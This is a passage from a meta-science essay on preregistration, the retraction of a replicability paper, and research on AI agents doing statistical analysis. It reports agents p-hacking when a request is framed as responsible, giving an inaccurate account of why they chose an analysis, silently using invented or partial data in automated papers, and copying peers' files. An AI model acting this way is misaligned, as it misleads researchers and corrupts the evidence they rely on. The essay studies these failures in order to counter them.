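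The missing plan mattered because the authors could have made the choices behind the 86% replication rate after seeing the data. They counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the confirmatory test. They also included laboratories' replications of their own findings and counted several replications of the same finding separately, so a few strong effects could raise the rate. Each choice is defensible, but a registered definition would have shown that the authors made it in advance.

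*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024), the final version of the critique, also explained what the project had set out to test. One of the project's authors had proposed a "decline effect", in which merely studying a phenomenon makes it weaker in later studies. The registered plan was to test that idea. The test found no decline, and the published article moved most of this material to a supplement and focused on replicability.

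*Nature Human Behaviour* investigated for more than seven months and asked Jessica to act as a reviewer. She reports in a later post that she also searched for the preregistrations that the paper said existed for its pilot studies, and found only a handful. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice cited a lack of openness about the original hypotheses, the false statement about preregistration, measures and analyses that the authors had chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting.

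The authors had explained part of this before anyone criticised them in public. In April 2023, Protzko, Nosek and Jonathan Schooler, who led the Santa Barbara laboratory, wrote to an editor at another journal that had reviewed the manuscript. They said the project had always aimed to test both whether effects decline and whether rigorous practices go with high replicability. They regarded these as the same question because they believed careless methods caused the decline. Most of them thought the stranger version of the decline effect implausible or impossible, and once no decline appeared, they saw little reason to discuss it at length in the main text.

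The letter gives an understandable reason for the change of subject, but it doesn't explain why the article described the new analysis as preregistered. After the retraction, the authors accepted that the paper contained inaccuracies. Boing Boing (2024), quoting *Science*, reports that they promised to correct these in a new manuscript, which the journal had invited, and to consider the other criticisms. One of the critics disputed this account in a comment on Jessica's post, writing that the journal had only been open to considering a different paper and that the errors were more than an embarrassing mistake.

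Gelman, replying to Jessica, thought the journal had held the paper to a higher standard than most, though he did not defend the paper. He pointed out that unsupported causal claims and missing preregistrations are common, and that journals rarely retract papers for them. This seems right, and it makes the case more worrying. The false statement was easy to check, yet Elson, who had looked through the project's repository, did not question in his report whether the central analysis was registered. Critics looked harder because the paper was about rigour and written by famous reformers. An ordinary paper with the same false statement would probably still be in the literature.

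The retraction does not show that the 16 findings are false, nor that preregistration fails to improve replication. The authors could have avoided its most embarrassing ground by stating in one sentence that they had planned to study something else and chosen the replicability analysis later. *Should meta-scientists hold themselves to higher standards?* similarly recommends that researchers say when they did not follow best practice, explain why, and adjust their claims. The causal claim would still have been unsupported, but readers would have known to treat it as exploratory.

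### A careful plan for a weak theory

Some critics think preregistration does not help even when the plan is honest and detailed. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject both the strong argument for preregistration, that it solves statistical problems such as the rise in false positives when researchers run many tests, and the weak one, that it makes researchers think harder about their theories and methods. As Maziarz describes their view, evidence is credible when a theory explains the phenomenon well, and correct use of significance tests is no substitute for that.

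Suppose a theory says only that lonely people shop differently. A team registers a plan to compare how much lonely and other people spend, follows it exactly, and gets p = 0.03. Following the plan kept the false positive rate at 5%. But the theory fits either higher or lower spending, or a difference in when lonely people shop, so the result hardly tests it. A better theory would make a prediction that few rival explanations share, and registering a vague prediction does not make it more specific.

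*A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a reply by defenders of preregistration, concedes much of this, agreeing that unregistered work can be excellent and registered work worthless. Gelman's defence in *Why I continue to support the science reform movement despite its flaws* (2023) is less direct. He argues that when researchers could get a significant result out of almost any data, they had little reason to measure things well. If reforms such as preregistration make that harder, sloppy studies are less worth running, and researchers have to think about design again. The argument is attractive, although the 193 pairs only partly support it, since the preregistered studies had larger samples but no fewer positive results.

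Researchers can also improve the study itself. The blogger matti (2024), in *RETRACTED ARTICLE*, passes on advice from Gelman that includes describing the treatment fully, making it stronger, and measuring its outcome better. None of this requires preregistration, and a researcher who followed it would probably gain more than one who preregistered a poor design. But a researcher can do both, and Szollosi and colleagues' argument does not show that a preregistered plan is useless once the theory is good.

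Preregistration can be useful even when the theory is bad. The idea that studying an effect makes it fade is very weak, but because the Protzko team had registered its test, outsiders could discover that the prediction had failed and that the paper had switched to a different question.

Researchers also disagree about exploratory research. Rubin and Donkin (2024) argue that exploratory tests can be more convincing than confirmatory ones, because a researcher who is openly exploring has less reason to force a result. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) think that researchers need preregistration when they test a theory but not when they look for one. *Don’t Interfere with my Art* accepts that registration may help less at the guessing stage, but warns that readers will mistake the guesses for strong evidence. Both sides can be right if researchers label exploratory results as exploratory, which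 takes almost no effort and addresses the warning.

### Tuning the plan before registering it

Maziarz makes a different objection, which applies even when researchers follow a perfect plan exactly. He argues that journals reward results that differ from the existing literature, and that results depend heavily on small choices about design and analysis. So researchers who must preregister will choose, in advance, the design most likely to give a publishable result. He calls this "pre-hacking". Each team is honest about its own study, but together the teams try one variation after another, much as a single p-hacker would, and produce careful studies that contradict one another.

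The second premise is well supported. SCORE's analysts often reached different answers from the same data. Maziarz cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse one kind of brain-scanning experiment. Maziarz also cites Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), who pooled evidence from 19 social science projects and found that results varied about as much with research design as with analysis, and much less with the group of participants.

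He gives the example of older allergy drugs, some of which cause a dry mouth. Patients who get a plain sugar pill can guess that they are not taking the drug, and those with a dry mouth may expect to improve. A company that wants a large effect can register a trial with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that also dries the mouth. Doing so breaks no rule, and the published report will match the registered plan.

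His other medical example is weaker. He describes trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab that enrolled only patients with a particular biological marker and reported large benefits, while a later trial in other patients found no significant benefit. But choosing patients whom a drug is likely to help is good medicine, and it is misleading only if the company then claims that the drug works for everybody.

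If a drug does nothing for anyone under any reasonable design, a pre-hacked plan still produces a false positive only 5% of the time, because the researchers tuned it before they had the data, whereas p-hacking can raise that rate many times over. Pre-hacking therefore mostly finds effects that are real but narrow, and the harm comes when authors describe them broadly. A plan can help by stating which patients took part and which placebo they received.

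Pre-hacking is harder to dismiss when many teams work on one question. If 20 teams each register a test of the same useless drug, about one will get a false positive. A reader could search the registry, find the other 19 plans and see that the positive result is the exception. Maziarz replies that this won't fix the literature when every team has varied its design, because differences in design spread the results further than chance would. He is probably right, but the reader is still better off with a registry, because without one the 19 failures might leave no trace.

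Maziarz does not recommend abandoning preregistration. He suggests testing treatments whose effects are large enough to survive changes in study design, and running every reasonable analysis of a dataset instead of choosing one. The second idea combines well with preregistration. If a team registers twenty analyses and promises to report them all, it can still choose a favourable set, but it must disclose much more than a team that registers one.

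### More work, and some stress

Preregistration also takes extra time. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, a survey by Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022) found that researchers considered it a net benefit and recommended it, but said it could make projects longer and more stressful. Researchers have to decide how to handle exclusions and missing data before seeing any data, and some of those decisions will turn out to be wrong. They then have to explain each change publicly, which may be one reason so many don't report their changes.

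Some of the work of preregistering a study replaces later work, because a researcher who chooses the sample size and statistical test before the study will spend less time on those decisions afterwards. Unlike with a registered report, she can also start collecting data on the day she files the plan.

Researchers have also worried that journals would find preregistered papers dull or take longer to review them. Van den Akker and colleagues found no sign of this. Review took an average of 258 days for the preregistered studies and 269 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The preregistered papers received slightly more citations (18.3 against 15.1) and appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. These comparisons cover only published papers, so they cannot show how many preregistered studies were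 rejected everywhere or never written up. Review times may also have been similar because referees did not compare the preregistered papers with their plans, which would have taken extra time.

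## AI agents as data analysts and replicators

Preregistration keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but programs increasingly make that choice. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, so a researcher can give it a dataset and a question and get back a finished analysis. In a survey by Lyttelton and colleagues in early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists said they regularly used such agents. Because trying another analysis now takes almost no effort, agents make p-hacking easier, but they could also make published work easier to check.

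### Blunt requests and polite ones

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would p-hack for a user. They gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, four published papers that had found no effect, and had each agent analyse each paper ten times under each of eight prompts, for 640 sessions in total. Under neutral wording, the agents' estimates stayed close to the published ones. Both agents refused and called it misconduct when a prompt openly asked for a significant result, but they carried out the same search when a prompt described it as a responsible way to report uncertainty.

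Refusals also depend on the model. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests ranging from innocent questions to blatant academic fraud. The Claude models resisted best, while the Grok models and early GPT models did worst. One of the two people behind the test works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, though he took part in a personal capacity.

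Researchers who hope for a significant result rarely demand one outright. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested agents with a more ordinary-sounding request. They simulated trials of a programme to help people find jobs, each with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They told the agents that a team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and that the agents could explore the data as they saw fit. They ran the same test on data from three published economics experiments, after scrambling who had received the treatment or inventing a treatment that nobody had received.

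| Agent | Data (no true effect) | Reports with p at or below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Simulated | 54% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Simulated | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Simulated | 98% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Three real experiments | 97% |

An honest test would give a false positive 5% of the time. The simulated data had nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured twice, which allowed 18 tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive about 60% of the time. The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables.

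The false positives came from choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same data, not from errors in the agents' code. Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on thousands of new simulated trials that also had no true effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the expected 5%, so each program was a valid test of one hypothesis.

The prompt also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so a careful reader would have had some warning, but the p-value was still meaningless. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect on employment to the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result every time, compared with 98% of the time when there was no effect. A significant result from this agent, under this prompt, is therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. Some agents corrected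 for the number of tests they had run, but this did not work because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

### What the logs show

An agent's log can show how it reached its result. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding on immigration and public support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions and reported the one about government responsibility for the unemployed (p = 0.012) because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Earlier in the log, it had described running the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

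To find out whether the result had driven the agent's choice of analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent from the beginning on random subsets of 16 countries. They used 500 subsets in which the agent's original analysis gave a p-value at least as low as before, and 500 in which it gave a higher one. The agent picked that analysis again 79 times in the first group and 32 times in the second, so its description of its own conduct was wrong. Correcting for this preference raised the p-value to 0.030, which is still significant.

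The finding also went against the think tank's politics, since it linked higher immigration to lower support for welfare. Political steering worked better on older models. Miao and colleagues (2026) told agents to adopt views for or against immigration, and the agents' estimates followed those views. Gunsilius and colleagues got the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration views found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned view. However, GPT-6-Luna also found significant effects in 97 of 99 datasets that contained no real effect, so newer models may still search for strong results even if they no longer favor an assigned view.

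The models in the table are recent, but agents change every few months, so these findings may soon be out of date. The same agent can also behave differently on different data. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis if that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

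### Systems that write the whole paper

Some systems run a whole research project, from idea to manuscript. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a machine learning problem invented so that the models could not have seen it before. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for sorting sequences of coloured shapes. Machine learning researchers develop a method on training and validation data, then measure it once on set-aside test data. Measuring many methods on the test data and reporting the best one is the field's version of p-hacking.

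Both systems decide which of their experiments to write up using an internal score that takes test results into account. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each system, ranked from best to worst on all the data, and reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. The systems' choices would have stayed the same if they had ignored the test data, but they favoured experiments with strong test results, even where the training and validation results were weak.

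Luo and colleagues also flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the data, so an honest method could expect at most 80% or 70% accuracy, respectively. One Agent Laboratory run reported 71% when the maximum was 70%. It had tested its method on only part of the data and did not disclose this in the paper. Another run invented its own data, also without disclosing it, to speed up training or prototyping, according to its log. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs. However, neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either reported only favorable measures.

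Readers would struggle to notice any of this. An automated auditor that saw only the finished papers classified 51% of them correctly, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly. Both systems used language models from 2025 or earlier, but a newer model would not remove the bias as long as the scoring procedure still uses the test results.

### One hundred and fifty agents, one dataset

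If one agent's choices can decide the result, a reader could give the same question to many agents and see how much they disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, a study from February 2026, gave agents different personas and had them test the same hypothesis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, copied the design of an earlier project in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on the same market data. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund, and each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed.

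The agents disagreed, mostly because of a few identifiable choices. The middle half of their estimates of yearly growth in trading volume spanned more than 10 percentage points. Whether an agent counted volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Both measures are reasonable, but when a fund's price rises, its trading grows faster in dollars than in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

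Gao and Xiao then had AI referees comment on each report, which left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports removed much of it, but largely because the agents copied those reports. In early trial runs, agents that could reach one another's files found and copied them, so Gao and Xiao isolated each agent. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams had. Agreement among 150 agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among 150 people, because the agents run on a few underlying models and tend to make the same choices.

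The experiment cost $1,558, or roughly $10 an agent for three rounds of work, and took about 25 hours. The human project had used 343 researchers and 27 person-years of work.

### Rerunning published analyses

These prices make agents attractive for delayed checks, at least where the data already exist. An earlier effort to reproduce 110 social science papers, cited in *PaperRepro* (2026), involved 347 researchers. In 2025 Brodeur and colleagues compared human-only teams, AI-assisted teams and AI-led teams, and the AI-led teams did worst. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system meant to overcome this weakness by running the code it writes and feeding any errors or mismatches back to the model.

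Agents have since improved. In *Read Paper Write Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of social science papers. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the published ones more than 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a particular software setup, did better mainly because it processed far more text, which made it slower and more expensive.

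An agent's performance also depends on its instructions. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fixed software problems unprompted while rerunning the original code. Codex did not always do so, and with the same instructions it completed only 47.2% of the tasks correctly.

A more serious problem arises when the instructions hint at the answer. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post, describes a test of both agents on 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when the prompt suggested that the published results were right, Codex's accuracy on results that did reproduce rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, but its success at spotting results that did not reproduce fell from 90% to 60%. In a companion study, where each agent analysed the same question 20 times, a prompt of this kind raised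 the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed, but the agent left out the rule for how many of them had to be significant for the hypothesis to count as supported. A journal that uses agents to check papers should therefore not tell them that it expects the paper to pass, and should have ordinary code apply the decision rule.

Gao and Xiao also used agents for a robustness check. For each of ten papers from a leading management journal, one agent listed the reasonable ways to analyse the data. Before any estimates were made, a second agent judged which analyses were valid. A third ran all the valid ones, and a fourth reviewed the work. This took hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper. Fixing the list in advance partly serves the purpose of registration, because no agent could drop an analysis after seeing its result.

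The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, but many of the conclusions were fragile. Depending on the paper, the main finding kept its sign and stayed significant in 0% to 78% of valid analyses, and for six papers the share was below 20%. Five papers included robustness claims that their own data did not support. By comparison, 74% of the reanalyses by human experts in SCORE supported the original claim.

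This gap probably reflects the method as much as the papers. SCORE's analysts each chose the analysis they thought best, while the agents ran every option that the second agent had approved, including those most likely to overturn the result. The second agent also set the standard for significance and judged the headline analysis of three papers to be invalid. Some of those judgements may be right, but a human expert would need to confirm them before anyone called a paper wrong. The method already looks useful, at this price, for finding the choices on which a result depends.

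### An agent that writes its plan first

Replication requires more of an agent than rerunning code, because the agent must first find new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the work of SCORE's replication teams. It used 39 papers that human teams had already tried to replicate. The replication met its registered criteria for success for 20 papers and failed to meet them for 19, so an agent that approved every paper would be right only about half the time. Earlier tests had often included only papers whose results held up.

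The test has three stages. In the extraction stage, the agent reads the paper, records the claim and methods, and searches the web for new data. In the generation stage, it preregisters the hypothesis, data and analysis, then runs the analysis. In the interpretation stage, it checks what it ran against its plan, compares the results with the original study, and decides whether the claim replicated. GPT-4o scored most steps from 0 to 100 by comparing them with the human team's documents.

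| Model | Found at least one of the right data sources | Plan | Running the analysis | Interpretation | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 19 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 11 of 19 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 19 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 of 19 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 19 of 39 |

The agents did worst at finding data. No model found all the sources the human team had used for more than 3 of the 19 studies, even though Nguyen and colleagues accepted a link to the right organisation's home page. They gave every agent the right data before the second stage so that these failures would not affect the later stages.

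GPT-5 agreed with the human team on 77% of the papers, which is not very impressive given that it had the new data and, in the main test, the human team's own code. Prediction-market traders, who had neither, were typically right about 73% of the SCORE claims in their test. The two sets of claims differ and both are small, so the comparison is rough. But an agent that can run the replication ought to do far better than someone guessing its outcome. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

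Some errors are hard to notice because the program still runs. In one run, GPT-4o translated a team's code into another programming language and forgot to load the data. When the program crashed, the agent fixed the crash by loading a file with a similar name. The program then ran without an error message but gave the wrong answer. GPT-5 and o3 had about 80% fewer crashes than GPT-4o, but a crash at least makes it clear that there is a problem.

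The preregistration rule is less strict than its name implies. A human replicator registers a plan before seeing the new data, but the agents already had the data when they wrote theirs. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human team's code, GPT-5 spent longer exploring the data, which led it to write a better plan. Such a plan can help an agent organise its work, but the data may have shaped it.

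It is also unclear how well the agents kept to their plans. The plan score measures how closely a plan resembles the human team's registration, so an agent could score well and then ignore its plan, or score badly with a sensible but different plan. Even the resemblance is uncertain, because plan scores fell to between 43 and 54 when GPT-5 did the scoring instead of GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues name departures from the plan as one cause of wrong verdicts but do not count them. Only the agent itself routinely compared its plan with what it did, in the third stage. A stricter test, discussed in later sections, would withhold the data until the agent had filed its plan and have someone else make that comparison.

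### What cheap agents leave undone

An agent can rerun shared code, try other analyses of shared data and, with help, test a claim on an existing survey. Two fifths of SCORE's replications used existing data, so such tests are a large share of the checks social scientists could run. The agent's part might cost a tenth of the $750 that teams in health research receive for a replication of this kind.

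An AI agent needs a paper's data to check its analysis, and most authors in SCORE's sample had not shared theirs. An agent can email authors to ask for data, but they may not reply. If journals required authors to share their data and code, agents could check many more papers at little extra cost.

Agents save much less time when a replication needs new participants. In 19 of the ReplicatorBench papers the original study was an experiment, so human teams had to recruit and pay participants and run it again before an agent could analyse the results. If agents had designed the cancer project's replications and written up the results instantly, the average paper would still have taken 143 weeks, down from 197.

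## Preregistering for a language model not yet released

Researchers increasingly use language models to produce data as well as to analyse it. A nutritionist might collect food diaries from people on a new diet and have a model judge on which of two days each person ate fewer calories. The model's answers then replace expensive measurements in a statistical test. Preregistration protects such a study much less than it protects a clinical trial, because the nutritionist can see the model's answers before she files her plan.

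### A plan filed after the result

In the blood pressure trial, the readings don't exist when the team registers its plan, but a researcher can test a released language model before registering. The nutritionist can give it the diaries, find no effect, reword her instructions (the prompt), and try again until one version gives a significant result. She then registers that version and runs it as if for the first time. The time stamp is genuine and she follows the plan exactly. Anyone who repeats her procedure on the same model will probably get similar answers, so the finding looks reproducible.

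A researcher who labels text with a language model can try many models and prompts until one gives the result she wants. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts for each task, then compared the conclusions with those from human labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Even without any intent to cheat, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. These models are now old, but AI agents, which often p-hack without being told to, could run the same search in minutes. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance, but this doesn't help if the researcher has already seen what that choice produces.

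### Four steps

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes requiring researchers to wait for a model that nobody could have tried.

1. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, with as many attempts as she likes.
2. She registers the procedure, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. She waits until a company releases an eligible model.
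4. She runs the registered procedure on the first such model and reports the result.

The registration has to specify more than an ordinary one does. It gives the exact prompt, the model's settings, the texts the model will read, the formula for the outcome and the statistical test. It also defines what counts as an unusable answer and how such answers will be handled. The hardest part is the eligibility rule, which must be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the families of models and setting measurable conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The rule should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or the first eligible model gives too many unusable answers.

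### Twenty models and two effects that do not exist

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models read 100 peer reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020 and labelled each as written by a human or by AI. The public did not have capable chatbots then, so the true share of AI reviews was almost certainly zero, and the researchers counted an estimate of 3% or more as a successful hack. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food logs from people who had received no treatment, and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in 49 of the pairs. The researchers counted it as a hack if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, which would falsely suggest that a treatment had worked.

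The researchers ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between August 2025 and May 2026. They tested each model in 11 configurations, or combinations of prompt and settings. Some prompts were plain, some leaned towards the desired answer, one included worked examples, and others put ten items in a single request. For every hack, the researchers checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model to be released.

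The hack failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) in the review task and in 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diet task. A researcher might get more hacks past the protocol by choosing her configuration strategically, so they also simulated one who registered the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model, and another who registered the one that had succeeded most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks, and at least 50% when they considered one company's models at a time, though some of those groups were very small.

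They also followed their own protocol. On 25 March 2026, after testing the earlier models, they registered the configurations, thresholds and eligibility rule. The last model before that date, GPT-5.4, had produced seven hacks, one in the review task and six in the diet task. Only one of the seven succeeded on Grok 4.20, the first model they judged eligible. Seven cases from one pair of models are little evidence on their own, because anything unusual about either model affects all seven. GPT-5.4, which had come out shortly before the registration, was also missing from its list of pilot models. The omission made little difference, since none of the five hacks on its predecessor, GPT-5.3, succeeded on Grok 4.20.

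### How much was luck?

If each answer were a coin toss, a model would reach the threshold, choosing the second day at least 53 times out of 100, in 31% of runs. A hack that came from luck would then fail to carry over about 69% of the time even if the protocol had no effect, because the next run is a new set of tosses.

Comparing what the next model did after a hack with what it did after a failed run can separate luck from real influence. The published results for every model and configuration make this comparison possible.

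| | Diet task | Review task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the threshold | 44 of 184 (24%) | 23 of 197 (12%) |
| Next model reached it after a hack | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Next model reached it after no hack | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |
| Models on which at least one configuration reached it | 15 of 18 | 12 of 19 |

In the diet task, a configuration that had just "worked" was hardly more likely to work on the next model than one that hadn't. The 72.7% failure rate is about what luck alone would produce. The overall success rate of 24% is a little below the 31% expected from coin tosses, probably because every run used the same 100 pairs and a model that judges calories well must end up near 49%.

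The prompts seem to have had little influence. The three that leaned towards the second day produced it 49.7% of the time on average, compared with 50.6% for the plain prompt. Two other configurations used the plain prompt with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, so that the model picks its most probable next word. One of them also restricted the model to its more probable words, which should have made almost no difference. At least one of the two reached 53% on eight models, but both did so on only four of those.

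The diet task is therefore poor evidence that a tuned configuration loses its influence on the next model, because tuning had hardly any influence in the first place. The protocol still did what preregistration is supposed to do. A researcher who could search all 11 configurations would have found the result she wanted on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers, but if she had to commit to a successful configuration and try it on the next model, she would have found it 27% of the time.

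A false positive rate of 27% is still far too high, largely because Thomas and colleagues set a low threshold to detect small shifts. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59 out of 100. Only two of the 184 diet runs reached 59%, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither configuration did so on the next model. A stricter test would let through far fewer false results, but it would also have left the experiment with almost no hacks to block. A determined researcher would try hundreds of prompts, and this experiment doesn't show how well the best of those would carry over to the next model.

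The nutritionist could also guard against luck more easily, by registering her procedure for the current model and running it on diaries she had not yet collected. The argument for waiting for a new model therefore depends on hacks that don't come from luck, where a prompt consistently pushes one model's answers in the same direction.

### Biases that successive models share

The review task contains some hacks of that kind. With the plain prompt, models labeled 0.4% of the reviews as AI on average. A prompt that described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases raised this to 1.5%. The next model also reached the threshold more often after a hack (26%) than after none (10%), so some of the influence carried over.

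The leaning prompt's effect carried over most between models from the same company. With that prompt, five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, labelled 3%, 8%, 4%, 3% and 4% of the human reviews as AI, before GPT-5.5 dropped to 1%. A researcher who had registered the prompt for "the next OpenAI model" would have succeeded four times out of five. Under a rule covering all four companies, she would have succeeded once, when GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.3 by two days. Much of the protection in this task therefore came from the next model being made by a different company. Thomas and colleagues recommend against registering a single company's models, but note that readers would at least see when a researcher had done so.

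Listing several companies helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, they may share more of their remaining errors. If every model underestimates the calories in a salad with dressing, a diet that replaces sandwiches with salads will appear to work on the next model too.

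The first step of the protocol also allows what Maziarz calls pre-hacking. A researcher can look for a prompt that gives the desired answer on every current model, and such a prompt is more likely to work on the next one. The simulation tested this with a researcher who chose the configuration that succeeded most often, but she had only 11 to choose from.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether a prompt's influence carries over from one model to another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts to make particular models better at chess puzzles, then tested those prompts on other models. One prompt helped all seven of the others, while the prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five of the seven worse. Those prompts were tuned for correct answers, which are the same for every model. A prompt tuned to exploit one model's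 quirk might carry over less.

### Whose release date counts?

The protocol depends on the researcher not having access to the confirmatory model at registration. It is doubtful that the experiment met this condition with its own confirmatory model, Grok 4.20. xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list the model as live on 10 March, 15 days before the registration. Thomas and colleagues used the 31 March date given in *Grok 4.20* on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter seems to have offered a beta version earlier, since a stored copy of its *Grok 4.20 Beta* (2026) gives a release date of 12 March. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April for the same model on Google's platform.

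Nothing suggests that Thomas and colleagues tried Grok 4.20 early, and the version they tested may have differed from the first one, because OpenRouter lists scores for two. But a less scrupulous researcher could have tuned her prompt on Grok 4.20 for two weeks, registered it, and then reported a result on a model that OpenRouter dated after her registration. If xAI's date had disqualified Grok 4.20, the first eligible model would have been Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the seven hacks would have carried over.

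An eligibility rule should therefore name the source of the release date and exclude any model that had an earlier public beta. That wouldn't stop the company's employees and invited testers from trying a model before they register a study of it. They could use another company's model, or at least declare their access. The rule's wording should also be clear to outsiders. The registration covered "mid-tier" models, and an outside reader might well disagree that Claude Opus is one.

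### When the newer model is the wrong test

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether true effects pass the rule, since a rule could block every false result by blocking all results. They resampled the food logs so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, then measured how often an effect found on one model appeared again on the next. For comparison, they reran the same model on newly resampled logs. The two detection rates were close, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size, so changing models caused no detectable loss of power. They again used the lenient 53% threshold. With 100 pairs and perfect labels, a true rate of 60% would pass that threshold about 94% of the time but would pass a 59% threshold only about 62% of the time, so a real study would usually need more items.

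The diet task is simple, though, and newer models may handle other honest procedures worse. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warned that prompts written for other models might not work immediately because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), the benefit of asking a model to reason step by step when writing code fell across versions in two model families and rose slightly in a third. If a finding disappears on the next model, the first result may have been a hack, or the prompt may not suit the new model. A registered accuracy check on items with known answers would help distinguish these explanations.

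A newer model can't fairly test some claims. If the claim is about one model, for example that GPT-5.4 favours certain job applicants, a different result on its successor may be true of the successor without refuting the claim. Claims about forecasting have another problem. If a researcher reports that a model can predict election results from local news, the next model may have learned those results in training, so its results could match the claim without any prediction taking place.

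A more basic limitation is that the new model labels the same texts. The registration template from Thomas and colleagues tells researchers to answer "no" when asked whether they have collected data, because the new model has produced no output. But in the diet example the diaries already exist, and the nutritionist may have read them. If the diet does nothing but 60 of her 100 participants happened to eat less on the second day, an accurate new model will report 60% and she will have a significant result (p = 0.03). She could also use a current model's labels to find a subgroup in which the diet seemed to work, register that subgroup, and expect a good new model to agree. Running another model on the same diaries is therefore a robustness check, and a replication would need new diaries. The protocol works better when the model's answers are the whole dataset, as in studies that use models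 as stand-ins for survey respondents. In *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro argues for preregistering experiments on agents.

### A ten-day wait, or a hundred human labels

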